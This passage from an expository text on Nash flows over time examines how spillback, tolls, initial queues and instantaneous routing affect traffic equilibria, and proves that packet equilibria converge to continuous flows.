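No split is an equilibrium, although the two roads' cost functions differ only at exactly half the traffic. Randomizing doesn't help, because with infinitely many drivers it only produces another split. If each cost rose steeply but continuously from 1 to 2 around the halfway point, some split would make the two costs equal.

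### Queues that block other roads

In the fluid model, queues take up no space. On real roads, a long queue can reach back past the previous junction and hold up drivers who are heading elsewhere, which traffic engineers call spillback. With spillback, network-wide FIFO still holds when there is one origin and one destination, and researchers have extended thin flows to this setting. But Rosner and colleagues note that equilibria may no longer be unique and may never reach a steady state.

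Boyles, Melson and colleagues (2013) found that there can even be infinitely many equilibria if a queue before a fork holds up traffic to both branches. Suppose two cars per minute approach a fork whose branches each have capacity 1, take equally long and lead to the same place. If half the drivers choose each branch, nobody waits. If everyone chooses the left branch, only one car per minute can pass, and a queue builds up before the fork. A driver who switches to the right branch still waits in that queue and saves no time. Every split is therefore an equilibrium, and the worst one has a queue that grows forever.

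In this example existence is trivial, but the equilibrium condition is almost no help in predicting what drivers will do. Boyles and colleagues consider the multiplicity of equilibria an artefact of the model, which assumes that speed does not fall until traffic reaches a critical density. They suggest letting speed vary with density below that level.

### Tolls and overtaking

Tolls break network-wide FIFO even with a single origin and destination. Rosner and colleagues study drivers who minimize travel time plus a fixed toll on each road they use. A driver who pays for a faster road can overtake someone who set out earlier on a free one. The best route may then depend on drivers who haven't set out yet, as it does with several origins.

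In their first example, two roads lead to a bottleneck with capacity 1, and two cars per minute set out. One road takes no time and has a toll of 2, while the other takes a minute and is free. A minute of travel costs 1. For a driver who sets out at minute t, there are two equilibria:

| | Everyone pays the toll | Everyone takes the free road |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the bottleneck at | t | t + 1 |
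| Wait at the bottleneck | t | t |
| Total cost | t + 2 | t + 1 |
| Cost if this driver alone switches | t + 2 | 2 in the first minute, then t + 1 |

If everyone pays the toll of 2, a driver who switches to the free road travels a minute longer and finds that the queue has grown by a minute. The two extra minutes exactly offset the toll saved. If nobody pays, each driver has the same place in the queue as when everyone pays, and everyone's cost is lower by 1. Without tolls, all equilibria of this model have the same travel times.

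An equilibrium still exists, at least over a finite period. Rosner and colleagues cite an existence theorem by Graf and Harks, which applies because the cost remains continuous when a fixed toll is added to a continuous travel time. The fixed-point method therefore works without network-wide FIFO, but the step-by-step construction does not carry over directly.

The equilibrium may also never reach a steady state. In another example from Rosner and colleagues, the wait on the toll road is 1/3 of a minute after the first phase, 4/9 after the second and 13/27 after the third. It keeps approaching half a minute over infinitely many phases without reaching it.

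Graf, Ritter and Vargas Koch (2026), in *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls*, recover a form of thin flow by measuring time at the destination. Two drivers who meet at a junction may have set out at different times and paid different tolls, so their entry times are of little use in determining what they should do next, but they face the same choice from there on. For each junction and each number φ, the new description gives the latest time at which a driver can leave the junction and still have arrival time plus remaining tolls be at most φ.

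The equations for one value of φ also contain terms for larger and smaller values, shifted by the tolls. They characterize equilibria, but we can't solve them one moment at a time as we can without tolls. If the inflow is strictly below the minimum-cut capacity, queues stay bounded and approach the set of possible steady states, though they may never reach one.

*Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (Graf, Harks and Schwarz, 2026) answers the converse question of which traffic patterns an authority could turn into an equilibrium by setting tolls that vary over time, for networks with a single destination. Drivers may have different origins and value time differently. If all transit times are positive and the traffic ends after a finite time, suitable tolls exist for every pattern in which no traffic leaves the destination after arriving there.

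### Equilibrium from every state

An infinitesimal driver who deviates changes no queue, so the others have nothing to react to. This removes most of the difference between fixed-path and adaptive players. In the atomic game, an adaptive player can block another by following them to whichever gate they choose, without being worse off. In a Nash flow over time, a driver who could revise their route at every junction would still find the original one quickest.

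Subgame perfection still requires an equilibrium from every traffic state, including states that only a large group of deviating drivers could bring about. The step-by-step construction can start from existing queues as well as from an empty network. Olver and colleagues' uniqueness and continuity results also cover starts with existing queues, provided every queue is on an active road.

Other states can violate this condition. Suppose the two-road example, with an inflow of 2, starts with a five-minute wait at the bridge. Crossing the bridge would take 7 minutes, so everyone takes the ring road, which has just enough capacity. After four minutes the wait at the bridge has fallen to one minute, and from then on each road receives one car per minute. This is an equilibrium, although at first the queue is on a road that nobody should take.

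The fixed-point method looks more promising for general states. Travel times should remain continuous in the drivers' choices even with an initial queue, and drivers already on their way can count as traffic with separate origins.

### Drivers who follow current queues

A Nash flow requires drivers to predict queues correctly. In 2020, Lukas Graf, Tobias Harks and Leon Sering proposed an alternative, the instantaneous dynamic equilibrium. At every junction, drivers take a road on a route that would be quickest if the queues stayed as they are at that moment.

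On the two roads, the concepts coincide because drivers join the only queue on their route as soon as they set out. The concepts differ if a queue is further away. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes plus a wait near its end, currently 5 minutes, and another takes 13 minutes without waiting. If the queue will be gone before the driver reaches it, a driver in a Nash flow takes the first route and arrives after 10 minutes. In an instantaneous equilibrium, the driver takes the second route, because the first seems to take 15 minutes given the current queue.

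Since these drivers ignore the future, the equilibrium can be built forward in time even if they have different origins. Graf, Harks and Sering did this for networks with one destination and constant inflow rates, and proved existence for several destinations by a less constructive argument. With one destination, everyone arrives in finite time if the inflow is bounded and eventually stops. With several destinations, this can fail even if all drivers share an origin. In one example, some traffic drives in circles forever in every instantaneous equilibrium, like Ismaili's atomic drivers with satellite navigation.

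An instantaneous equilibrium is not a Nash equilibrium in travel times, since a driver with better forecasts could often arrive sooner.

### From packets to flows

Real traffic consists of separate vehicles, so continuous equilibria are useful only if they resemble atomic ones. Olver and colleagues (*Journal of the ACM*, 2026) prove that they do for a single origin and destination with constant inflow. In their atomic model, packets of equal size set out one at a time. A packet of size β takes β/ν to enter a road of capacity ν, while later packets queue behind it. As the packets shrink with the total inflow fixed, the arrival times in every packet equilibrium approach those of the Nash flow.

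The proof treats packet equilibria as approximate equilibria of the continuous flow:

1. Replace each packet by a continuous mass of drivers who take the same route and wait for each other at every junction. If the packets were in equilibrium, no driver can then save more than a small amount of time, at most proportional to the packet size.
2. In such an approximate equilibrium, everyone also leaves each junction on their route at most slightly later than the earliest time at which they could have reached it. A driver who fell far behind would let too many others overtake.
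3. If these delays are small enough, arrival times stay close to those of the exact equilibrium forever.

The third step is the hardest because drivers keep making small errors, which might add up. Olver and colleagues show that these errors don't reinforce each other. If a queue becomes slightly too long, later errors may shorten it, but they don't keep pushing it further from its equilibrium length.

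In the game of Scarsini and colleagues with two departures per step and roads with transit times of 1 and 2, the equilibrium with the lowest total travel time has no queue, but only because the second player is indifferent between the roads. If we halve the vehicles and the time steps, the transit times become 2 and 4 new steps. The second player then takes 3 steps on the fast road, including the wait behind the first player, and 4 on the slow road, so a queue forms. In the Nash flow, everyone takes the fast road until the wait reaches one original step, and all later drivers have a travel time of 2 original steps. As vehicles shrink further, every equilibrium must approach this outcome, and the one without a queue disappears.

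Results about continuous flows therefore also hold for small enough packets. For example, if the inflow is at most the minimum-cut capacity, queues stay bounded in packet equilibria on any network with one origin and one destination. For fixed-path players, Cao and colleagues had proved this only on series-parallel networks, though for vehicles of any size.

The convergence theorem assumes that a packet equilibrium exists. In this model, existence follows from the ordering argument, because the packets share an origin and the packet that set out first wins ties.

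With several origins and destinations, that argument fails, and the existence of a Nash flow can't replace it. In Ismaili's network, the Pursuer and the Evader have no pure equilibrium. But if a continuous stream replaces each player and all transit times are positive, the theorem of Cominetti and colleagues guarantees an equilibrium on the same roads. For small vehicles, this yields only the approximate equilibria of Sering and colleagues, in which the time a vehicle could save by changing its route may never fall to zero. The convergence theorem of Olver and colleagues doesn't extend directly to this case either, because its proof relies on the packets approaching a unique continuous equilibrium.
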